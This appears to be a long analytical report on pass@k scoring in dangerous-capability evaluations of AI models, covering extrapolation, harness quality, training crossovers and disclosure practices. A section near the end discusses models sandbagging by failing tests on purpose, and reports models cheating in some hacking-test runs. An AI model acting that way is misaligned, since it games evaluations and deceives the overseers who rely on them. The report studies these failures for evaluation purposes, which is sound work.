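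| Attempts | Three exercises at 50% | Three at 5% | Four at 0.2% | Whole suite (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 18% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% | 95% |

A report that stopped at ten attempts would show 43%, less than half of what 1,000 attempts would reach.

On any one exercise, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. An exercise with success rate p usually stays unsolved until k gets close to 1/p, and by 3/p the model has solved it about 95% of the time. The suite's curve averages these individual curves, so the easy exercises produce nearly all of the early rise and the hardest ones produce the late rise. As a rough guide, the gain between 10 and 100 attempts comes mostly from exercises with success rates between 1% and 10%.

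In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed that pass@k can keep rising well past 100 attempts. They gave small open models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of 128 competition mathematics problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. These models are long out of date, but some later studies of how pass@k grows reuse the records of these attempts.

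Many of the curves roughly followed a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same number, 10^b. In the mathematics example, a hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share from 17.1% to 1.6%, a factor of about eleven. A single problem with a 17.1% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts would have essentially no chance of remaining unsolved after 10,000.

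In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts. The average failure rate falls much more slowly because a small number of problems have success rates very close to zero.

The simplest case is a suite whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. About one task in k has a success rate below 1/k, and those tasks keep the unsolved share from falling faster. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls as a power law with exponent b at large k exactly when the density of tasks with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1)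 near zero. An even spread gives b = 1. A smaller b means that more tasks have success rates near zero and the curve climbs more slowly. At b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share.

The power law holds only while harder tasks remain to be solved. In the ten-exercise suite, every exercise has at least a 0.2% chance of being solved on each attempt, so the unsolved share drops from 5% at 1,000 attempts to 0.1% at 3,000. If some tasks are impossible, the curve levels off below 100%.

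### Predicting attempts that nobody ran

Evaluators who can run only 50 attempts per task may want to estimate what 1,000 would show. They usually plot the logarithm of the score measure against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with this method. Neighbouring points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some points are much noisier than others. The early part of a curve may also have a different slope from the later part.

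They instead estimate how difficulty varies across the tasks and calculate the curve from that. They assume the success rates follow a beta distribution, a two-parameter distribution that can concentrate near 0, near 1, at both ends or in the middle. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most probable, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution. Every task contributes to the fit, including those with no successes, because zero successes in 50 attempts is likely at some success rates and very unlikely at others.

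To test the method, they took records of 10,000 attempts per problem, gave it at most 10,000 attempts across the whole benchmark (about 80 per problem), and compared its predictions with the full record. On mathematics and programming problems, its predictions were closest to the true values at nearly every budget and every k. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The straight-line method often predicted scores above 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the estimated success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, consistently underestimated scores at large k.

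Kazdan and colleagues also recommend spending more attempts on the harder tasks. A task with a 25% success rate and one with a 75% rate will both fall within a hundred attempts, so measuring the difference precisely is a waste. For a simple version of the estimate, they calculate that the best number of attempts for a task is proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)),

which is largest when p = 1/(2k). For pass@100, that means concentrating on tasks that the model solves about once in 200 attempts. Evaluators don't know these rates in advance, so the practical rule is to give the next attempt to whichever task looks hardest so far, and among equals to the one with the fewest attempts.

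In simulations, this rule did much better than equal allocation when a few very hard tasks were hidden among many easy ones, but made little difference when most tasks were hard. On the real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the rule's benefit from that of the fitting method. The rule also makes an outsider's work harder because n differs from task to task, so no single attempt count describes the test.

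Researchers disagree about how far to trust such predictions. With one attempt per task, a score of 10% could come from a model that solves every task a tenth of the time, or from one that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Pass@100 is almost 100% for the first model and 10% for the second. A second attempt per task would distinguish these two models, but it would not distinguish every such pair. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that for any n and any larger k, there are two distributions of task difficulty that give identical results in n attempts but different values of pass@k. Adding tasks doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same ambiguous results.

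They then measured the ambiguity on four sets of results from Brown and colleagues' data. With 16 attempts per problem and no limit on the number of problems, the share left unsolved after 1,000 attempts could vary by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, the factor was 183, so the unsolved share could be anywhere from about one problem in 900 to one in five. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics problems shrank to about 3%. A real test has a limited number of tasks, so its uncertainty is larger.

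Singh and Singh also found a case where the beta method put the unsolved share at least 85 times too low. Nearly all the failures came from one problem out of 127, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. On average, that problem left about 0.2% of the benchmark unsolved at 1,000 attempts, so the predicted score was almost right. But the method had effectively missed the one hard problem, which might be the task that matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation. In the other three cases, the method put the unsolved share somewhat too high.

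An outsider can make a quick check with a bound from the same paper that requires only one point on the curve. If a share U of the tasks is unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between U^(k/n) and U. The ten-exercise suite has 57% unsolved after ten attempts. After 20, at least 0.57², or 33%, must remain unsolved, so pass@20 is between 43% and 67%. The true figure is 51%. For pass@100, the range is 43% to above 99%, which is almost no information. The bound also assumes that U is accurate, which it won't be with few tasks.

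Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested a long extrapolation. Yang fitted a flexible statistical model to 256 attempts per problem, recorded its predictions of how five trained models would compare with the model they started from, and then ran 4,096 attempts on the hardest problems. Every result fell inside the predicted 90% range. But at 4,096 attempts the ranges were about six percentage points wide, roughly ten times the differences they were meant to detect, and the central prediction was wrong about which model would do better in two of the five comparisons. Problems with success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% will both usually show no successes in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, a model has a 98% chance of solving the first at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

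Such predictions are useful for deciding how many attempts to run, but they only weakly support a rule-out claim, which depends on the rare successes that n attempts cannot detect. A developer that publishes a predicted pass@1,000 should label it as a prediction and also report the pass@n it measured.

### Reading the right-hand end

The last stretch of a published curve is the most informative part. If pass@k is still rising there, more attempts would have given a higher score, so the final figure reflects the number of attempts rather than the limit of what the model can do. The gain is best measured over a doubling or a tenfold increase in attempts, because the gain per attempt always shrinks. In the ten-exercise suite, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds 28 points, but that is only 0.03 points per attempt and would look nearly flat on a linear axis. Measured over doublings, the suite's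 score rises from 36% at five attempts to 43% at ten and 51% at 20.

A curve that is still rising at its end does not always mean the evaluators stopped too early. If they stopped at 50 attempts because the attacker they had in mind could make only 50, they answered the question they asked. Lucky guesses and unreliable checkers can also keep a curve rising. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, so a wrong solution might pass if the model submitted it often enough.

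If a report gives pass@k for every k, the last step also reveals how many tasks the model solved exactly once. A task with two or more successes counts in full at k = n − 1, because any n − 1 of the attempts must include at least one of them. A task with a single success counts for only (n − 1)/n at that point. The last step therefore comes entirely from tasks with one success:

tasks solved exactly once = (pass@n − pass@(n − 1)) × n × number of tasks.

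Suppose a report on 40 exercises with ten attempts each gives a pass@9 of 43.5% and a pass@10 of 45%. The model solved 18 exercises, six of them only once (0.015 × 10 × 40). With six single successes, an eleventh attempt at every exercise would add roughly half a solved exercise on average, so the curve has not levelled off.

The last point on the curve also rests on little data, because six of the exercises were solved only once. If each of those six has a true success rate of 10%, the model would fail about two of them in a repeat of the whole test, and it would probably solve a few that it failed the first time. At k = n, each exercise counts only as solved or unsolved, so the middle of the curve deserves more weight. On a 40-exercise suite, a rise of five percentage points at the end of the curve represents only two exercises.

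### When the curve is flat

A flat curve at zero may mean that the model can't do the tasks. In Brown and colleagues' tests, all eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem, while other small models solved some. The researchers suspected that Pythia had seen less code in training. The zero scores are strong evidence about those models under those conditions, because 10,000 failures put the upper bound on a success rate at about 0.03%.

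The same flat line appears if a fault in the evaluation makes every attempt fail. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at just one of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. Brown and colleagues also ran known correct programs through the CodeContests tests. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one correct program failed. Faults in the tools or harness can also make every attempt fail, and no number of attempts will reveal them.

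Nearly identical attempts also flatten a curve. Pass@n equals pass@1 only if every task had the same result in all n attempts, which would be odd for a suite with more than a few tasks. A reader who sees equal scores should suspect that the temperature was very low or that the software reused cached responses.

Training can produce a milder version. Yang took two small models trained to solve mathematics problems and compared them with the model both had started from. Each failed all 128 attempts at 33 of 1,060 problems that the starting model had solved at least once. More than half of the failed attempts on these problems gave the same wrong answer. Some of the 33 are probably bad luck, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. But in an earlier batch of 22 such problems, one of the models still hadn't solved 13 after 4,352 attempts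 at each. When Yang gave the model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to some of these problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

A curve can also flatten for a while and then rise again. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in half of a suite on any attempt, and a 0.1% chance for each task in the other half. Its pass@k is 50% at ten attempts, 51% at 20 and 52% at 40, which looks like a ceiling, but it reaches 82% at 1,000. The suite has no tasks of medium difficulty, so extra attempts solve few new tasks for a long stretch. Evaluators who write some easy exercises and some very hard ones could produce this shape without meaning to.

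An outsider can't tell from the curve alone which of these explanations is right, but a developer can find out with little effort. If a known solution passes the checker, the answer key is probably sound. If the failed attempts gave many different answers, they weren't copies of each other. And if the model gets partway through the hard tasks, the curve is more likely to rise later.

### When two curves cross

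Developers often argue that a new model is no more capable than the last one, so the old safety assessment still applies. Whether the new model is more capable can depend on k. Suppose the older model solves each task in a suite 10% of the time, while the newer one solves half the tasks 60% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time.

| Attempts | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
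| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% |

Accurate comparisons make the newer model look three times as capable as the older one at one attempt, about equal at seven and much weaker at a hundred.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that a common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produces this pattern. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models, the versions before this training, on mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics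 benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Training left more problems with success rates near 100%, fewer with rates such as 10% or 20%, and more with no successes. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve and doesn't teach it fundamentally new reasoning.

One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach right answers through wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this training method (RLVR) does encourage correct reasoning, because it looks better when a success also requires sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's successful solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least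 one sound solution for 24 of them. That is good evidence for easy problems, but they could check only a handful of the harder competition problems.

Yang objects on statistical grounds that a real crossing requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, which separate error bars at each k can't establish. Yang applied a stricter test to nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings may still be real, because the tests often had little power to detect small ones. At k = n, the gap between two curves is the number of tasks only the first model solved minus the number only the second solved, divided by the total number of tasks, so it often depends on a few tasks.

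The length limit on each attempt can also hide a crossing. Yang ran one trained model and its base model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the base model ran out of tokens in 31% of attempts and the trained model in 12%, and the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 64. With about 32,000 tokens, both usually finished, and the base model moved ahead at k = 15. A developer that gives two models the same limit may still handicap the one that writes more.

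With the longer limit and 1,060 new problems, Yang found that the curves clearly crossed for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but not for two with 7 billion. The smaller trained models led by 8 and 11 points at one attempt and trailed by about two points at 128. The whole loss came from 33 problems on which they kept repeating a wrong answer, and they stayed ahead when those problems were excluded. Most of the other hard problems had become easier, so the effect was much narrower than a general loss of ability.

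Other results also suggest that the pattern is not universal. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the curves crossed on competition mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one, and that both trained models did better than their base models on logic puzzles. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that the model began to solve some it had never solved in 256 attempts, but stopped solving a growing number of others. Pass@256 could therefore fall even though the model had learned something new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of its ability.

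Most dangerous-capability evaluations test agents that use tools, and the limited evidence on such agents points the other way. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained and base models were almost tied at one attempt, and the trained model pulled ahead as k grew. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved, which would happen by chance about one time in nine if the models were equally good. When questions with independent searches are included, those counts rise to ten and two, which is harder to attribute to chance.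 A developer that compared these two models only at pass@1 would have found almost no improvement.

Models with equal scores can also differ in which problems they solve. Zhai and colleagues' two models each solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems without tools within 64 attempts, but each solved three that the other missed. In a suite of hacking exercises, three newly solved exercises could matter even if the total stayed the same, because an attacker who still has the older model can use it for the exercises the newer one no longer solves. To support a claim that a new model adds no danger, a developer would need to compare it with the older model on the same tasks, at the number of attempts an attacker could make, and report how many tasks only the new model solved.

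## Weak testing that a pass@k curve does not show

An evaluator can publish a complete pass@k curve based on many attempts and still have tested the model badly. Two evaluators might give the same model the same hacking exercise. The first uses a harness that often loses the output of the model's commands, and the model succeeds in 1% of attempts. The second has fixed that fault, and the model succeeds in 40%. The first runs 100 attempts and the second runs five.

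The first evaluator reports a pass@100 of 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the second reports a pass@5 of 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Anyone who judged effort by attempt count would trust the first evaluator more because it ran twenty times as many attempts, even though its score was lower. The first evaluator would need about 250 attempts to reach 92% with its faulty harness.

The first evaluator's curve is still climbing steeply at 100 attempts, so a careful reader would notice that more attempts would raise the score. Running more would be an inefficient way to make up for a fixable fault in the harness, but the curve gives no sign of that fault.

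### Twenty attempts without tools

Something similar happened in 2024 with CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. In part of it, models have to find and exploit memory errors in small C++ programs. The models scored poorly, and Meta concluded that in their current state they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or cyber defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Its prompt gave the model a program's whole source code and asked for a single input that would break the program. The model had to reply with only that input, so it could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked.

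They built a harness called Naptime that let the model reason at length, search the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It checked each proposed solution automatically and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. They ran both the original prompt and the new harness up to 20 times per task. The table shows the results for the buffer overflow tasks, in which the model has to write past the end of a block of memory and make the program print a score it could not normally produce.

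| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The headline result was a rise from 0.05, the score Meta reported for GPT-4 Turbo, to 1.00. The higher score used both a new harness and more attempts, but the table also shows the effect of each alone. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with twenty attempts using the original prompt and 0.71 with a single attempt using the new harness.

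More attempts with the original prompt would not have closed the gap. Every success with that prompt earned only half credit, which a model could get by submitting an input of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected the curve to level off around 0.50. The GPT models hit the right length more often because their answers varied more than those of the Gemini models, whose curves stayed almost flat.

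Even the new harness missed some ability. It kept Meta's wording, which left out that the model needed to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence with this information, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

A second group of tests asked the models to crash a program. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution from some of these tests. Better crash detection then raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score with the original prompt from 0.12 to 0.26. The score rose to 0.32 with ten attempts and was still 0.32 with twenty. The same model reached 0.55 with Naptime, although an outsider would reasonably have read the earlier curve as showing the model's limit.

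Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime than with the original prompt on one attempt (0.22 against 0.27), but much higher on twenty (0.58 against 0.32). An evaluator who compared the two setups by trying each task once would have picked the original prompt, which was the worse choice for twenty attempts. A more complicated harness gives the model more to get wrong in any single run, so attempt counts also matter when choosing a harness.

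Meta's test could not have detected the ability even if the models had it. Meta may still have been right that these models, now long out of date, posed little threat. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to security researchers' daily work. According to a critic of company testing, the next version of Meta's test, CyberSecEval 3, listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but used the same method.

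### A harness that suits other models

A harness can also be adequate for most models and poor for one. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that METR's basic harness worked well for most leading models but not for DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that often repeated the same failed action. METR switched to a harness that has the model propose six commands at each step, rate each one twice and run the best, and the scores rose significantly. Someone who saw five attempts per task for every model would have assumed that the models had been treated equally, even though the basic harness would have put DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage.

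A model's success rate also depends on how much information evaluators give it. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks, with three levels of advance information about the attack. None of the levels included a working exploit or instructions for writing one. The first two gave similar results, but the third substantially raised the success rate of all four models. Each model made only one attempt per network at each information level, but with so many networks, the choice of level probably affected the average far more than a second attempt would have. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much an attacker would already know, as well as how many attempts the attacker could make.

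### The disputed RE-Bench scores

A disagreement over RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research ability, is harder to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24 when Anthropic ran it on four of the test's problems, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert. According to the same critic, the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's hands and had earlier scored 0.51 in METR's on the same four problems. The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models, which the critic took as a sign that Anthropic's elicitation was poor.

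Anthropic attributed the mismatch with METR to "internal infrastructural differences", which it did not describe. It warned that the scores were not directly comparable and hoped to reduce the differences in a future release. It did not discuss METR's higher score.

The two testers may have counted attempts differently. Anthropic reported an average, while METR usually keeps the best of several runs. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, METR treated the best of 16 half-hour runs as the result of eight hours' work. It used different run lengths and harnesses for other models.

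If the 0.51 is a best-of-several score, that alone could explain the whole gap. A model that scores 0.60 on one run in five and 0.11 on the rest averages 0.21, and the best of eight such runs averages 0.52. In that case, the two testers could have had equally good harnesses. The critic acknowledged that they hadn't looked into how METR reported its results, so the case is weaker evidence of poor elicitation than it appears from the two scores.

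The scores of the individual runs would settle most of this, because an outsider could then calculate both testers' results the same way. Anthropic published a chart showing the middle half of the scores, but only for "non-failing trials". It did not say how many trials failed or whether the 0.24 includes them.

### More attempts or longer ones

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between many short attempts and a few long ones. If the budget is B tokens and each attempt uses L of them, the evaluator can afford B/L attempts. Writing F(L) for the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds, the chance of at least one success is

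1 − (1 − F(L))^(B/L).

Longer attempts raise F(L), but an evaluator with a fixed budget can run fewer of them. Suppose an attempt of 100 commands succeeds 2% of the time and one of 1,000 commands succeeds 30% of the time. Ten short attempts use as many commands as one long attempt and have an 18% chance of at least one success, so the long attempt is better. If it succeeded only 15% of the time, the short ones would be better. If the attack instead takes at least 150 commands, the short attempts will always fail, and their pass@k curve will be flat at zero however many the evaluator runs.

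Long attempts let the model build on what it has already found. If it tends to get stuck on a bad idea, short attempts help because it starts afresh each time. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several theories about a flaw within one run, but they found this very inefficient and recommended separate runs instead. Their results show that separate runs can still be too short. On the original crash tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the number of attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling their maximum length raised it to 0.76, with the same maximum total of steps in both cases.

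McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how newer models perform on longer attempts by giving each model far more tokens than usual and having it summarise its earlier work when it ran short of context space. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased scores by 12 percentage points on average. On a test of medical conversations, a budget over 600 times the usual one increased them by 0.3 points. A short limit can therefore lower a score by a lot or by almost nothing, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing how the score changes with the budget.

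Hacking was one of the areas where longer attempts kept helping. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, the scores of all ten models were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as still rising if it grew by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, judged by the last doubling, which is a low bar. They also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, partly by solving harder tasks. A token limit that was generous for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, even if evaluators make as many attempts as before.

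They then compared one long attempt with several short ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget helped most on questions that the model answers without tools, and least on tasks where it works with files and programs that change as it goes. Hacking exercises are tasks of the second kind, but the comparison did not include them. If the pattern holds for hacking exercises, a high attempt count is least useful there, even though developers advertise one most often for those tests.

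Five attempts in this study are also not comparable to five attempts in which the model answers once, because McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. In one version of the experiment, they told the model whether each answer was right. In the version without feedback, most scores fell when they graded only the first or last answer.

Some developers now publish results for attempts of different lengths. OpenAI plots the GPT-5.6 models' success on ExploitGym, the large exploit-writing test, against the number of tokens they produced, with separate results for two-hour and six-hour limits. If a model does clearly better with six hours, the two-hour limit was cutting off attempts that could have succeeded. OpenAI also plots pass@1 against tokens for a test of finding flaws in browser software. These charts show the gain from longer attempts, and a pass@k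 curve shows the gain from more attempts, so a model's results can level off on one and still improve on the other.

The same limits can also be tighter for some tasks than for others. *RangeFactory* allowed one hour and 300 turns per attempt on every network. In the larger versions of the same networks, the models typically made 51–74% more tool calls and took 71–84% longer, so they came closer to those limits.

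### Refusals and deliberate failure

Repeated attempts help when a model fails by chance, but a model may refuse a task every time. If it refuses 90% of attempts at random and would otherwise succeed half the time, it succeeds in 5% of attempts, which puts its pass@100 above 99%. If it instead refuses the same dangerous tasks on every attempt, its score on those tasks is zero at every k. That score reflects the model's safeguards, and someone who gets around them might succeed half the time.

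How evaluators count refusals can determine whether a model scores above or below an expert baseline. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on one of its biology tests, where the expert baseline was 80%. Counting refusals and evasive answers as successes raised the score to 83.8%. That figure is an upper limit, because the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong, but the lower score alone would have been misleadingly reassuring. Evaluators can also test a version of the model without safety training. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on both the released model and such a version, but used one in its biological tests only "when available".

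Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose produces the same string of failures as a model that lacks the ability. Repeating the test can't expose a model that fails on purpose every time. If the model slips and succeeds in 1% of attempts, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of catching it.

This possibility limits what evaluators can conclude from any number of failures. If a model is equally likely, before the test, to have a dangerous ability or to lack it, and a model with the ability has a one-in-five chance of hiding it throughout the test, the probability that the model has the ability never falls below about 17%, however many attempts fail. To lower it further, evaluators need evidence that the model isn't hiding anything, such as its internal reasoning or the effect of further training on the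 same tasks. METR acknowledged that its tests of DeepSeek-V3 were not robust to this kind of behaviour and that it had not checked for it.

### Flattering the evaluator

Evaluators can also publish a curve that makes their testing look stronger than it was, by accident or on purpose. The table lists five ways this can happen and the published detail that would reveal each.

| Practice | Effect on the result | Detail that would reveal it |
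|---|---|---|
| Near-identical attempts | The curve levels off early, so more attempts look pointless | Sampling settings, any reuse of stored responses, and the number of distinct answers per task |
| Choosing k afterwards | The score lands on the convenient side of the threshold | A dated plan with k and the threshold, and scores at other values of k |
| Excluding runs | Inconvenient successes or failures disappear | The number of runs started and excluded, the reasons, and the score with and without them |
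| Including saturated tasks | The curve looks high and flat | The number of attempts and successes on each task |
| Cheap, short attempts | The attempt count looks impressive | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and the share of attempts that hit them |

Including saturated tasks, which the model solves nearly every time, in the average obscures how much extra attempts help on the other tasks. In a suite of 40 exercises, for example, a model might always solve 30 and solve each of the other ten in 1% of attempts. Average pass@k would rise only from 75% at one attempt to 77% at ten, making the model appear near its limit. On the ten hard exercises alone, it would rise from 1% to almost 10%.

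A test can saturate quickly. OpenAI replaced most of its older hacking challenges with 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7%. Extra attempts could have added at most 3.3 points, so a flat curve on that test would not show how hard the evaluators had tried. In 2025, Anthropic openly declared a set of biology questions saturated and stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out danger.

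Excluding runs is sometimes legitimate, but it requires a judgement that outsiders usually can't check. METR left out every run that ended in a server error. METR's own software caused some of those errors, but the model probably caused others through careless work, and METR warned that leaving them out might inflate the scores. McFadyen and colleagues instead repeated any attempt in which a single response took more than 90 minutes.

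Throwing out successes is more worrying than throwing out failures, and models increasingly give evaluators a reason to do it by cheating. According to OpenAI, the UK institute saw GPT-5.6 Sol try to cheat in 12% of its runs on hacking tests. METR found so much cheating on its software tasks that its main measurement of the model depended heavily on how it treated those runs, and it did not consider the measurement reliable. If a model succeeds at an exercise twice in ten attempts, both times by using a shortcut, discarding those successes leaves a curve that is flat at zero, even though an attacker could use the same shortcut.

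Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes a useful correction of this kind, although it concerns a test of web research. Better cheating detection flagged nine more answers that the model had found in unintended ways. Anthropic disclosed that it marked them wrong without rerunning the test, and it gave both the old score (74.72%) and the new one (74.01%), so readers can see that the decision made little difference to the score.

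Evaluators can also leave out whole tasks. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, and said it omitted the rest because of technical problems with adapting the benchmark. The six missing challenges make up 15% of the benchmark, so the score on all 40 could lie anywhere in a 15-point range. Readers can calculate this range because OpenAI gave both numbers.

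### Comparing a rerun

If raters rewarded companies for publishing long curves, the companies might spend money on extra attempts that would be better spent on the harness. Attempts are easy to buy and count. Improving a harness takes skilled people, and outsiders may see only a higher score, which a developer has little reason to want if it hopes to show that its model is safe.

Even so, a developer that has published a full curve for 100 attempts per task can't later blame a missed ability on one unlucky run. If an attacker with a similar budget then succeeds easily, people will look for the cause in the harness, the limits, the refusals and the choice of tasks.

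A curve also makes an outside rerun easier to interpret. Suppose a government institute repeats the first evaluator's hacking exercise with its own harness and gets a pass@5 of 92%. If the first evaluator published only a pass@100 of 63%, nobody can say exactly how far apart the two evaluators' scores are at the same number of attempts. With the full curve, the institute can look up the first evaluator's pass@5, which is 5%. The tasks, the model and the number of attempts are the same, so the difference must come from how the two evaluators ran each attempt.

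Glazunov and Brand could make this comparison because Meta had published its tasks and prompt, which let them produce the missing curve themselves. Developers usually keep their most dangerous tasks private, so an outside tester with access to those tasks would need the developer's curve, or the counts behind it, to make the same comparison.

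## What reports disclose now and what a useful disclosure contains

Most large developers publish something about repeated attempts, but seldom enough detail to rebuild a pass@k curve. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index recorded what seven companies had reported. Anthropic gave pass@30 for its capture-the-flag exercises and pass@5 for a long virology test. OpenAI gave pass@12 for hacking exercises, often pass@1 for AI self-improvement, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions. The institute found no such settings from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no dangerous-capability tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

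A reader can't compare those hacking scores directly. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it is 79% at pass@30 and 46% at pass@12. The entries also give k but not n. The blank beside Google soon went out of date when Google stated its attempt counts for several tests in its Deep Think model card that August.

### The September 2026 reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The table covers the main hacking and biology tests in the two reports and is based on their written descriptions and captions.

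| Test | Attempts per task | How the score combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | Five in each of two set-ups | Mean, a three-attempt score and the total of full exploits |
| Anthropic, Firefox 147 | Five | Share of all attempts that succeed |
| Anthropic, OSS-Fuzz | Not stated | Share of attempts above zero, and number of top grades |
| Anthropic, ExploitGym | Not stated | Number of successful exploits within two and six hours |
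| Anthropic, RNA design | Eight | Mean, with individual runs plotted |
| Anthropic, virus-shell prediction | Eight in each condition | Spread of results, with individual runs plotted |
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, virology questions | Not stated | Mean |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | Five | Pooled, with full credit if any attempt fully succeeds |
| OpenAI, four tests of laboratory knowledge | Not stated | Not stated |
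| OpenAI, SHP2 protein prediction | Not stated | "The maximum result" |
| OpenAI, three other biological design tests | Not stated | Not stated |

For tests with many tasks, neither company lists the successes for each task in these descriptions. Even when both state five attempts, as for ExploitBench, they combine the attempts differently.

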